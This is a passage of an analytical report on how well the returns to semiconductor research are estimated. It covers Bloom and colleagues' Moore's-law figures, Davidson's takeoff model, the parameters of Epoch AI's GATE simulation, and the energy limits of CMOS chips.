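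These lower values need not contradict the estimate from density. A measure of progress that grows more slowly gives a lower r even if the research is identical. For example, counting how many transistors fit along one edge of a chip, rather than on its whole surface, gives growth of 17.5% a year instead of 35%, and an r of 2.6 instead of 5.1.

The official price index could also have made measured TFP growth too low. If Byrne and colleagues are right that the index missed much of the fall in processor prices after 2004, the factories' output grew faster than the statistics show and r should be higher. The problem affects only part of the period from 1975 to 2011, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 3 and 5.

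An r of 5 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a model of calculation per dollar. All of these values are still several times the 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues' results imply for the whole economy.

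## How far the estimate of returns can be trusted

The estimate that r is about 5 comes from dividing the growth of chip density by the growth of research effort. Anyone who uses it in a growth model assumes that this division is valid, that density is a good stand-in for useful hardware, and that Bloom and colleagues counted the right research. Anyone who forecasts with it also assumes that returns will stay the same. If AI does the research in the model, the modeler also assumes that AI researchers will bring the same returns as human ones.

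### Dividing one growth rate by another

The division gives exactly the right answer if density and effort both grow at constant rates. When they don't, the Jones equation tells us how large the error is. Over any period,

λ × ln(rise in effort) − β × ln(rise in H) = ln(g_H at the end / g_H at the start)

where each rise is a multiple, such as 18 for an 18-fold increase. If hardware improves as fast at the end as at the start, the right-hand side is zero. Dividing total growth in H by total growth in effort then gives λ/β, however unevenly effort grew in between. If progress has slowed, the division makes r too high, because part of the early progress came at a pace that the growth of effort could not sustain.

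Bloom and colleagues assumed that density grew at 35% throughout, which makes the right-hand side zero. If the growth rate had instead halved between 1971 and 2014, with the same total increase, r would be 4.2 if λ is 1 and 3.3 if λ is 0.4. Transistor counts grew at a steady enough rate that a halving before 2014 seems unlikely. But Intel's delays began around then, so assuming constant growth would cause a larger error if the calculation were extended to the present.

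Erdil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the general solution of the equation. Dividing growth rates works well when effort keeps rising and λ is large, but it can mislead when λ is small. Their clearest example is Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured its progress by how much less computing power it needed to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so dividing them gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the equation to the full record gave a λ of 0.39 and an r of 0.8, a third as large.

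Only one rate of progress was measured for each of the four other kinds of software, so estimating r for them required starting from a broad prior guess and updating it.

| Software | r from dividing growth rates | r from the fuller method | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Learning to play Atari games | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
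| Computer vision | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The fuller method gives a lower r every time. In the last four rows this is weak evidence of a general bias, since the prior guess had a median of 1 and pulled every estimate towards it. The chess result is more worrying because it is based on more than 250 observations.

The data that Bloom and colleagues used are not sufficient to apply the fuller method to Moore's law. Estimating the equation's three unknown constants requires at least four measurements of the technology, and more if the data are noisy. A density series that grows at exactly 35% every year has no variation from which to estimate them. Real yearly data would help only if research effort sometimes departed from its trend. For the US economy as a whole, total factor productivity and research effort rose together so closely (a correlation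 of 0.974) that 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for distinguishing λ from β.

The same data can't establish that research drives productivity. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that measured research had no effect. They extend this criticism to the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. The best reply is that we have other reasons to believe research matters, especially for chips, since transistors don't shrink unless somebody works out how to shrink them. This is convincing, but it only shows that λ is above zero.

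Even with a better dataset, it would be hard to tell how much research spending causes progress. Companies spend more on research when they expect it to succeed, so budgets may rise just before a burst of progress partly because companies see it coming. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that changed budgets but was unrelated to expected progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in chess and did not find a good one.

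Economists still use the simple division because the alternatives need so much data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research that speeds itself up, and each part of its condition for acceleration is again a ratio of growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns outside steady growth as future work.

### Density and useful hardware

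Growth models need the returns to calculation per dollar, which Tom Davidson estimated directly in *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Davidson measured research using the narrow count by Bloom and colleagues, including equipment makers, and extended it past 2015. The spending is adjusted for inflation rather than divided by wages.

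Davidson then compared hardware progress with cumulative research, all the research done up to a given date. The Jones equation provides a good justification for this comparison. If λ is 1, the equation implies that each doubling of cumulative research doubles H about r times, whether or not progress has been steady. The method therefore avoids the problem with Stockfish, but it requires an assumed value for λ and a reasonable guess of how much research came before the data begin.

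| Hardware and years | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| All chips, 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| All chips, whole period 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

All the growth rates are continuous. The first three rows depend on estimates of FLOP per dollar at three dates (1970, 2008 and 2018), while the GPU row uses Epoch AI's data on 470 models. Davidson chose the GPU figure of 5.2 as a central estimate.

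That is almost the same as the 5.1 from density, but the agreement is partly luck. With the same narrow count of research, density gave an r of 7.3. Davidson's figure is lower because FLOP per dollar grew more slowly than density and because inflation-adjusted spending grew faster than the number of researchers it could pay for. The estimate also depends on the choice of GPUs. With the same research growth of 5.4%, Epoch AI's trend for the best GPUs on the market gives an r of 4.4, and its trend for GPUs common in AI research gives 6.2.

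A more serious problem is that the GPU estimate compares progress in one kind of chip with research across the whole industry. Nvidia's research spending grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If that research alone had produced the gains, r would be about 2, but GPUs also improved because other companies learned to make smaller transistors. Davidson suggests that research on AI chips is the more relevant measure over short periods, when designers adapt existing manufacturing technology, and that a much broader measure is better over long periods, when progress may require new kinds of computing.

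Davidson and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, take r from density and the hardware growth rate from price-performance. If the same research drives both measures, a consistent value would be

r for price-performance = r for density × (growth of price-performance / growth of density)

The growth rate of 37% a year is equivalent to 31% compounded continuously, while the rate for density is 35%, so r should be about 4.5 instead of 5.1. The mismatch also affects how fast progress slows once research effort stops growing. With β at 0.2 and a starting rate of 31%, the growth rate halves in 16 years, but with a β consistent with the 31% rate it would halve in 14. These errors are small compared with the other uncertainties.

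The mismatch matters more when the two measures diverge. If price-performance grew at the 21% a year that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015, the same formula would give an r of 2.8. If prices change because of profit margins or memory shortages, the formula no longer applies, because research didn't cause the change. A modeller can safely combine the two sources only if price-performance is measured over a period long enough for such effects to average out and grew at roughly the same rate as density.

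### Whose work counts as research

Guzey and colleagues argue that four plausible corrections could eliminate the 18-fold rise in research effort. They offer this as a hypothetical exercise to show how fragile the figure is. The table adds the value of r that each step implies, with density growth kept at 35%.

| Correction, each added to those above | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
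| None | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Count only research in proportion to semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| Half of later semiconductor research served other products | 4-fold | 11 |
| The average researcher has a quarter as many ideas | None | Infinite |
| Older, more bureaucratic companies are half as effective | Falls by half | No meaningful value |

Bloom and colleagues replied in an appendix to the essay, asking whether anyone believes that the worldwide effort behind Moore's law, measured in researchers of constant quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues also call this implausible. The reply supports the claim that progress got harder well, but it is less useful to a modeller, who needs to know whether effort rose 18-fold or fourfold, because r differs by more than a factor of two between those cases.

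Some evidence supports the correction for other products. An employee of two of the companies wrote to Guzey and colleagues that most work there had nothing to do with density. Sensors, power supplies and radio chips use their own manufacturing processes. But the conglomerates of 1971 also worked on many things besides processors, so halving only the later figure is one-sided. When Bloom and colleagues gave such companies half weight throughout the period, measured effort grew faster and r fell.

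Correcting the estimate of returns for bureaucracy would be a mistake in most growth models. If large companies waste part of their research budgets, they will also waste part of their larger future budgets, and a forecast of what more spending will achieve should include that waste.

Guzey and colleagues also object to counting companies that design chips but pay others to make them. In the broad count for 2014, three of these companies (Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia) count as the equivalent of 102,000 researchers. It is hard to see how they made transistors smaller. But a better design can get more computation from the same number of transistors, so Nvidia's research belongs in an estimate for price-performance even if it doesn't belong in one for density.

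The count may instead be too small, because processor makers also benefit from research done elsewhere. They depend on ASML, the Dutch company that leads in machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and on foundries such as TSMC, which manufacture other companies' designs. Bloom and colleagues included 11 equipment makers, but advances in chemistry, optics and materials also came from universities and other industries. Omitting that research biases the estimate of r only if it grew at a different rate from the research they counted. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of a new field tend to grow faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. A broader count would therefore probably show effort growing more slowly, which would raise the estimate of r.

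Better computers, by contrast, probably make the estimate of r too high. Engineers design and test chips with computers, so Moore's law has helped to sustain itself. Guzey and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues kept chips in their study but dropped gene sequencing, partly because cheaper computing had contributed to it. Dividing research budgets by wages misses this help, because a dollar buys far more computing than it used to. If computing made up a tenth of chip research and computing per dollar grew 30% a year, true effort would grow about three percentage points faster than measured, at 9.8% instead of 6.8%, and r would be 3.6. A model that uses an r of 5 and also includes computing as a separate input to research counts the same help twice.

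The correction for talent is the hardest to judge. Bloom and colleagues make it by dividing by wages, which works only if pay rises in proportion to ability. Guzey and colleagues give examples where it clearly didn't. Steve Wozniak, who later designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about a fifth more than the average male graduate. If the chip industry lost a few exceptional people to software companies and hired many ordinary engineers instead, measured effort would rise even if the flow of ideas did not.

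Their assumed fourfold fall in ideas per person has little evidence to support it, since it comes from supposing that the typical chip researcher slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) treat the same problem more carefully in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. In their model, people choose between research and other work according to their abilities. As research expands, it draws in people with less talent for it, so researchers' average ability falls. They conclude from the distribution of earnings in each sector that the average ability of American researchers has fallen substantially.

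Ekerdt and Wu call the resulting loss of productivity transitory, because it comes from research taking a growing share of the workforce. That share can't rise forever, and once it stops rising, it should stop lowering researchers' average ability. Part of what looks like ideas getting harder to find would then go away, so β is smaller and r is larger than the raw data suggest. However, their evidence covers research across the economy, and the chip industry may have gained or lost talent at a quite different rate.

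Most of these corrections would raise r, with cheap computing the main exception. But a higher r doesn't always give a better forecast. If governments doubled chip research tomorrow, the new recruits would be less able than the existing researchers, at least at first. A modeller estimating the effect of such an increase has to allow for this, so the uncorrected figure is closer to the truth for that purpose.

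### Whether returns have stayed the same

Bloom and colleagues give a single r for 43 years, and because they hold density growth constant, their data can't show whether r changed. Davidson's table suggests it fell. From 1970 to 2008, r was 7.1. If it had stayed there, slower research growth after 2008 would have reduced growth in FLOP per dollar from 61% to about 38%. Growth actually dropped to 23%. Slower research growth therefore explains around 60% of the slowdown, and lower returns explain the rest.

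The fall in returns may be smaller than it looks. After clock speeds stalled, the industry needed time to move to designs that do many calculations at once. GPUs already worked that way, and their r of 5.2 for roughly the same years is closer to the earlier figure. An estimate that starts and ends on single dates is also sensitive to prices on those dates.

For the years since 2015, the estimate of r depends on which companies' research produced the gains. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 28% a year, compounded continuously, since the early 2010s. Davidson reports that TSMC's research spending was growing 4% to 5% a year, while ASML's grew 17% a year and Nvidia's 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. Dividing 28% by TSMC's rate gives an r of about 6, and dividing it by Nvidia's gives 1.5. The lower figure counts only one company's research, the same flaw as counting only Intel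 in the earlier period. Still, some of the companies that matter most to AI chips have expanded research much faster than the industry as a whole, so r for AI chips is probably below Davidson's 5.2.

These company figures end in 2021, before the AI boom. If research budgets have grown faster since then, as seems likely given the industry's revenues, a steady trend in price-performance could be a sign of either falling returns or delay. New research adds to a large stock of earlier work, so even a sharp rise in budgets takes years to have its full effect on the growth rate. Davidson puts the lag at more than ten years.

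The same delay softens the effect when budgets stop growing. After decades of 6.8% growth, one year's research amounts to about 6.8% of all the research ever done. A flat budget adds the same amount each year to a growing total, so hardware progress slows gradually, with no sudden break in the trend.

Hardware progress can slow even while research budgets keep growing. *Takeoff speeds report* puts the growth rate of yearly semiconductor research at around 10% in the early decades and about 4% recently. If it stayed at 4%, an r of 5.2 would eventually support only 21% annual growth in FLOP per dollar. Davidson therefore expected hardware progress to keep slowing during the 2020s, unless AI became valuable enough to push up research spending.

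So a modeller who extends the historical trend also assumes that someone will pay for the research it requires. When Davidson wrote, the semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion a year on research, or 13% of its revenue and 0.08% of world output. To keep density growing at 35%, this spending has to grow 6.8% a year faster than wages. If wages rise in line with world output, it would reach 3% of output in a little over fifty years, which is more than the world now spends on all research. At the same ratio of research to revenue, chip sales would then be almost a quarter of world output. That could happen if computers do much of the work in the economy, but if the economy keeps growing as it does today, funding would probably fall short much earlier.

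If AI spending plateaued, companies would stop increasing their chip purchases each year, and because of this link between revenue and research, the chips would also improve more slowly. A model with a fixed g_H includes only the first effect. The second might be modest, since other customers, such as phone makers, would continue to pay for some research, but leaving it out biases the forecast upwards.

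The value of r could also rise again. Guzey and colleagues observe that a study like this done a century or two ago would have covered mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes. Estimates for those technologies would have been little help in predicting the progress of transistors. Nicholas Bloom, in an interview they quote, agrees that progress in any single area eventually slows and says the open question is whether enough new areas appear. An r from the transistor era is an average over one unusually successful technology. The next technology might start with high returns or might not arrive when it is needed, and the data since 1971 contain no example of such a change.

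### From human researchers to AI researchers

Many growth models include AI in research, often by adding AI workers to human ones and leaving r unchanged. But the estimate of r measures the return to all research spending, because Bloom and colleagues converted whole research budgets, including the money for laboratories and equipment, into an equivalent number of researchers. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the equipment, research effort rises by a smaller proportion than the number of researchers.

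If people and equipment have equal Cobb-Douglas shares in research effort, doubling only the researchers raises effort by 41%. With an r of 5, hardware efficiency then eventually rises about sixfold instead of 32-fold. The gain is smaller still if researchers can do very little without more test chips and machines. Simulating experiments in software could ease this limit, and AI might also choose experiments better, but neither follows from the historical estimate.

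AI could also increase research effort much faster than the chip industry did. The 18-fold rise behind the estimate took 43 years. If AI brought about the same rise in three years, the speed of progress would depend heavily on λ, which we can't infer from the history of Moore's law. It would be lower if copies of one AI system all tried the same ideas, and higher if they shared results immediately and divided the work better than rival companies do. More research effort would also do little to shorten some delays. Davidson cites estimates of two to five years to build a chip factory, and a new manufacturing process is useful only once a factory can use it.

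Another problem is that the Jones equation treats research effort as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match one brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such a model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on those tasks. More computing power increases the amount of work, but only a more capable AI can take on new tasks.

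The example concerns AI research, but chip design and manufacturing have hard problems too. If the objection also holds for hardware, an r of 5 is too optimistic for large numbers of mediocre AI researchers, because they would quickly finish the work they could do and leave the rest to people.

An r estimated from human research could instead be too low for AI researchers as able as the best humans. Ekerdt and Wu describe how human research gets less productive as it expands, partly because the most talented people are already doing it and those who join are less able. If this also happens in chip research, it lowers the estimate of r, but it would not affect a workforce of identical copies of a capable AI. An AI more capable than any human might also find improvements that a larger human workforce would have missed, and we can't estimate how many from the historical data.

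Modellers can address some of these problems by keeping r fixed and changing how they measure research effort. They can treat equipment as a separate input, count AI researchers only for the tasks they can do, and test a wide range of values for λ. An r of about 5 is then most defensible if AI expands the whole research programme, including laboratories, at roughly its past pace, and least defensible if millions of AI researchers arrive within a few years and have to share the existing factories.

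## Hardware research inside simulation models

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 is the best-known early simulation of AI in which hardware progress depends on research. In the model, companies spend money on chips, hardware research and software research. All three raise effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. More effective compute lets developers train AI that does more tasks, including some hardware and software research. The AI adds to research effort, so chips improve faster and the next training run can be larger still. Davidson assumed a growth rate for spending, with a faster rate once investors notice what AI can do.

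*GATE* borrows much of this structure but gives spending decisions to an imaginary planner who knows how automation will unfold and wants to maximize people's consumption over the long run. Each year, the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research.

The model also measures research effort in dollars, so AI workers never appear as researchers. They speed up chip research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on it. The effect of AI on hardware progress therefore depends on how strongly that progress responds to research spending.

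### The hardware equation and its defaults

The model uses the Jones equation with yearly research spending, I, in place of research effort:

g_H = θ × I^λ × H^(−β)

A further factor slows progress as H approaches a ceiling. The calculations below leave it out, so they somewhat overstate long-run gains.

| Parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting growth of H, continuous | 27.5% a year | 23% to 35% | H doubles in about 2.5 years |
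| Hardware research spending | $100 billion a year | $10 billion to $1 trillion | Extrapolated from Intel's budget |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | Chess software, adjusted for the cost of researchers |
| β | 0.077 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.4 divided by returns of 5.2 |
| Compute lost each year | 30% | None given | GPU failures in one supercomputer |
| Adjustment cost exponent | 4 | 3 to 5 | Judgement |
| Adjustment timescale | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Time needed to build a chip factory |

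The starting growth rate is the best supported, since it is based on the price-performance of hundreds of GPUs. Epoch AI's online documentation allows for doubling times of two to three years.

The spending figure is a rough extrapolation from Intel's research budget, which was $17.5 billion in 2022. The model assumes that about 100 companies do significant hardware research, and that the second-largest spends half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on. That gives about $90 billion, which is then rounded up. The pattern fits the five cited budgets (Intel, TSMC, AMD, Nvidia and ASML) reasonably well. They total $37 billion, compared with the $40 billion the pattern predicts for the top five.

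An error in this figure changes the cost of faster progress. If the industry already spends $200 billion, raising research tenfold takes $2 trillion a year instead of $1 trillion. The starting growth rate stays the same, because the model sets θ to make the equation give 27.5%.

λ has the weakest connection to hardware. Its starting point is the value of about 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, the chess program, because no comparable data exist for chips. The model then multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to allow for the cost of hiring more researchers, which gives 0.14. For β, it divides the same 0.4 by 5.2, Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research from GPU data.

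With a λ of 0.14, hardware progress barely responds to research spending in the short run. Doubling spending raises the growth rate of H from 27.5% to 30.3%, and a tenfold increase raises it to 38%. If spending stays at double its steadily rising baseline, H is only 28% higher after ten years than it would have been. With the values for Moore's law (λ = 1, β = 0.2), the gain is 7.7-fold.

The growth rate of hardware progress also declines unusually slowly when research spending is flat, taking 47 years to halve. Over a decade or two, the model's hardware block therefore behaves much like a fixed trend, even though the planner can change research spending every year.

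### Returns to labour and returns to money

The factor of 0.35 means that 1% more spending buys only 0.35% more research labour, because the rest goes on higher pay and other costs. In terms of labour, the equation has a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.077, so r is 5.2. In terms of money, λ falls to 0.14 while β stays the same, so

r = 0.14 / 0.077 = 1.8

Both values describe the same research. After H doubles, holding its growth rate steady takes 14% more labour, and hiring that much more labour takes 46% more spending. To keep H growing at 27.5% a year, research labour has to grow 5.3% a year and spending has to grow 15.1% a year. At that rate of spending growth, a $100 billion budget passes $2 trillion within twenty years.

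Most of the gap between this 1.8 and the 5.1 from Moore's law comes from the units, so it doesn't show that returns to chip research are much lower in *GATE*. The same conversion lowers *GATE*'s returns to software research from 1.25 to 0.44.

The model treats 5.2 as a return to labour, but Davidson measured research in inflation-adjusted dollars, so the figure already includes any rise in researchers' real pay. Multiplying by 0.35 adjusts for that rise a second time, so the resulting 1.8 is probably too low.

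Epoch AI's documentation instead lists returns of 5.2 with a λ of 0.14, which implies a β of 0.027, about a third of the paper's value. This combination fits Davidson's method better because 5.2 is then a return to money. With these values, research spending has to grow only 5.3% a year to sustain 27.5% growth in H. Anyone who quotes a result from the model should check which β produced it.

Two models with the same r can give very different forecasts if they measure effort differently or use different values of λ. Each row below starts with H growing at 27.5% a year. In one case effort stays flat for twenty years, and in the other it rises tenfold at the start and then stays flat.

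| Parameter values | Effort measured in | λ | β | r | Rise in H over 20 years, flat effort | Rise in H over 20 years, tenfold effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, paper | Money | 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 98-fold | 400-fold |
| Epoch AI, documentation | Money | 0.14 | 0.027 | 5.2 | 170-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Paper, before the adjustment for cost | Labour | 0.4 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 98-fold | 12,000-fold |
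| Bloom and colleagues | Labour | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 41-fold | 250,000-fold |

Three of these rows have an r of about 5, but their results for tenfold effort range from 1,000-fold to 250,000-fold, and the highest exceeds the model's ceiling. Comparing r alone is reasonable for questions about the very long run if the units match, but λ matters at least as much as r for a forecast of the next twenty years.

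The factor of 0.35 is also implausible for large changes. It implies that ten times as many researchers would cost 720 times as much, or $72 trillion a year, which is about two thirds of world output. In the steady case, where labour grows 5.3% a year and spending 15.1%, the cost of a researcher would rise almost 10% a year faster than inflation for decades. A low value makes sense for a sudden boom, when companies bid for the same few engineers, but over twenty years high pay would draw more people into the field.

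In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the opposite worry, that the model treats research as something money can buy when progress may depend on a few exceptional people. Fradkin thinks there is plenty of unused talent but that it is hard to persuade those people to move into AI. The low λ already allows for some of this, so the model accounts for scarce researchers better than its use of dollars suggests.

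### Building up the compute stock

In *GATE*, 30% of existing computing capacity disappears each year. This rate is based on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 GPUs between 2012 and 2019. The GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average, which implies a loss of about 36% a year. But some failed much earlier than expected, and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted considerably longer.

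A 30% yearly loss of capacity is probably too high for chips without Titan's early failures. If only 10% of capacity were lost each year and the stock grew 32% a year, the same yearly additions would support a stock almost 50% larger.

Adjustment costs matter more. They represent the extra expense of expanding quickly, when chipmakers need factories, specialized machines and materials faster than suppliers can comfortably provide them. Let x be the capacity added in a year divided by the existing stock. Each unit of new capacity then costs

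((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

times what it would cost without any adjustment costs. Here a is the timescale of two years and χ (chi) is the exponent of 4. The table shows this multiple for the default exponent and for both ends of its range.

| New capacity as a share of the stock | Net growth of the stock | Exponent 3 | Exponent 4 | Exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
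| 60% | 30% | 2.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 70% | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200% | 170% | 10 | 39 | 156 |

The timescale is based on a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. The exponent lacks comparable evidence. *GATE* uses quadratic costs for ordinary capital and assumes that chips must be considerably harder to scale up. That is plausible, but the guessed exponent has a large effect on costs. At 70% net growth, raising it from 3 to 5 makes new capacity more than five times as expensive, as the table shows.

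The formula also sets a price for extra capacity but leaves out the time needed to build it. A planner in the model who pays enough can have the capacity in the same year, while a real buyer may have to wait for a factory to be built, however much they offer.

The default costs look too high for modest growth. Even when the stock of chips isn't growing, replacements for worn-out chips cost 2.3 times the basic price. The model also takes its starting H from the market price of an H100, which already included any premium buyers paid because chips were scarce.

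The default starting values are $200 billion a year of spending on compute and about 10^28 FLOP a year of capacity for running AI. If that capacity is the whole stock, the formula makes new compute almost 16 times as expensive as the H100 price implies, so $200 billion buys what should cost about $13 billion. With a stock of 10^29 FLOP a year, which is closer to outside estimates of all AI hardware, new compute is still about 4 times as expensive as that price implies.

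The formula also applies the same adjustment cost to better chips as to more chips, because it measures expansion in FLOP. If H doubles overnight while spending stays at $200 billion, the economy with the smaller starting stock gets only 26% more new capacity, because the planner pays a higher adjustment cost on the faster chips. In reality, an existing production line may need little new construction to make a better design, so the model understates the short-run effect of better chips.

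In a review that Epoch AI published alongside the model, the economist Ben Golub calls the model's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asks for a better justification of the formulas. But he praises it for applying hardware improvements only to new chips and software improvements to the whole stock of chips, a difference he considers critical for investment. In another review, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, asks whether advanced AI could build chip factories faster or bypass today's supply chain. The model cannot represent either possibility because its timescale and exponent are fixed. A user who expects either could shorten the timescale, but only for the whole simulation, including the years before such AI exists.

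### What the simulations show

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that AI investment in the default simulation is $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Actual sales of AI chips that year were around $200 billion. The simulation also predicts 23% economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

Because of adjustment costs, spending all $25 trillion on chips, 125 times the default starting budget, would buy only about four times as much new capacity as that budget would. The planner accepts such prices because automating the world's work would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.

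The announcement of *GATE* contains the most relevant result on weaker hardware progress. In the model, even with modest returns to both hardware and software research, the world economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This does not isolate the effect of hardware, because both returns change together. Epoch AI lists these returns among the parameters that matter most, along with the amount of compute needed for automation, and leaves a full sensitivity analysis for future work.

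The size of the gap in training compute helps explain why the result holds up. By default, AI can do every task once effective training compute reaches 10^36.5 FLOP. Using more compute when AI systems run can substitute for 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, so training only has to reach 10^34 FLOP. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 8.3 orders of magnitude less.

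Software can supply up to four of the required orders of magnitude. H supplies about 2.4 in twenty years if it keeps growing at 27.5% a year, or 2.0 if research spending stays flat and β is 0.077. The rest has to come from more chips and a larger share of them for training. That is not very demanding, since the largest training run used only about 0.5% of a year's starting capacity. Using all of that capacity for training would add 2.3 orders of magnitude.

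Weaker returns to hardware research therefore leave the planner only a few tenths of an order of magnitude short over twenty years, which extra spending can make up. Hardware would matter far more if automation needed 10^41 FLOP, the top of the model's range. Software could still supply no more than four orders of magnitude by default, so hardware and spending would have to supply almost nine, and world output limits spending.

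Potlogea and Ho also tested whether companies might underinvest in research because others share the benefits. The model represents this by dividing research spending by a constant, which they set to 10. Investment in 2025 barely changed, probably in part because λ is low. With λ at 0.14, dividing hardware research spending by 10 lowers g_H by only 28%. Making investors unsure how much work AI could automate had a much larger effect, lowering initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

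Some outside users found the results too aggressive, and others found them too cautious. Benzell and Fradkin report that even with the most pessimistic settings they could enter, the world economy grew by 10% a year in 2030. They object that a useful planning tool should allow for the possibility that growth doesn't take off. Greenblatt found the model's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median forecast, and thinks the model effectively ignores AI that is faster or better than people. For hardware, that criticism applies most directly to research, because AI can increase the research budget in the model, but AI chip designers, however good, have no effect beyond the money they bring in.

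Some of *GATE*'s limitations come from its use of a single planner, who avoids duplicated research, ignores rivalry between companies and accounts for benefits that no one company could capture. The model also has no market prices, so it can't show a memory shortage or a chipmaker raising its margins. Its paper names electricity supply and advanced chip manufacturing as constraints that adjustment costs may not fully capture.

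Small differences between simulations can also be misleading. The model has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and uses a numerical search to find the planner's best choices. Epoch AI warns that this search can fail, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. It describes the outputs as conditional forecasts that are more reliable about the general pattern of automation than about exact figures. Someone testing a slightly different λ or β should therefore repeat the simulation with several nearby values before attributing a change in the results to hardware.

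Fradkin would have preferred a simpler model in which people invest directly in effective compute and a single number sets how much they get, because he thinks the detailed version needs too many assumed formulas. A single number would not distinguish buying more chips from improving them, which matters if spending reaches its limits before research does.

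## Physical limits as a parameter

With a β as small as *GATE*'s, the hardware equation lets improvements continue over any timescale that matters. Even if research spending never rises again, H grows 2.6-million-fold in a century. If spending rises fast enough to keep growth at 27.5% a year, H grows almost a trillionfold over the same period and reaches about 10^30 FLOP a year per dollar. A one-dollar chip would then use roughly $6 million of electricity a year at today's prices, even at the best efficiency present chip technology could plausibly reach. A model that runs for many decades therefore needs a hardware ceiling, H_max, which *GATE* derives from the energy each calculation uses.

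### The energy limit of conventional chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the maximum number of operations such a chip could ever perform per joule. They count the energy used to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Transistors also leak current when they are off, and engineers in the early 2000s expected leakage to become the largest use of energy. Newer transistor designs cut leakage by orders of magnitude, so it hardly affects the estimate.

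The energy for transistors is the energy of one switch times the number of switches per operation. The energy for wires is

C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the voltage.

| Quantity | Range at the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | Thermodynamic minimum plus a margin for reliability |
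| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | Smallest multiplier circuit, with or without control circuits |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | About 2 today, and flat since 2007 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of transistors |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

The thermodynamic minimum comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A transistor probably needs ten to a hundred times more energy to hold a bit reliably. The minimum of 30 switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any moment.

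Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges many times. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. At the midpoints of the ranges, transistors and wires use about the same amount of energy, so perfecting only one of them could at most double efficiency.

The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. The limit for 16-bit operations is therefore 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold.

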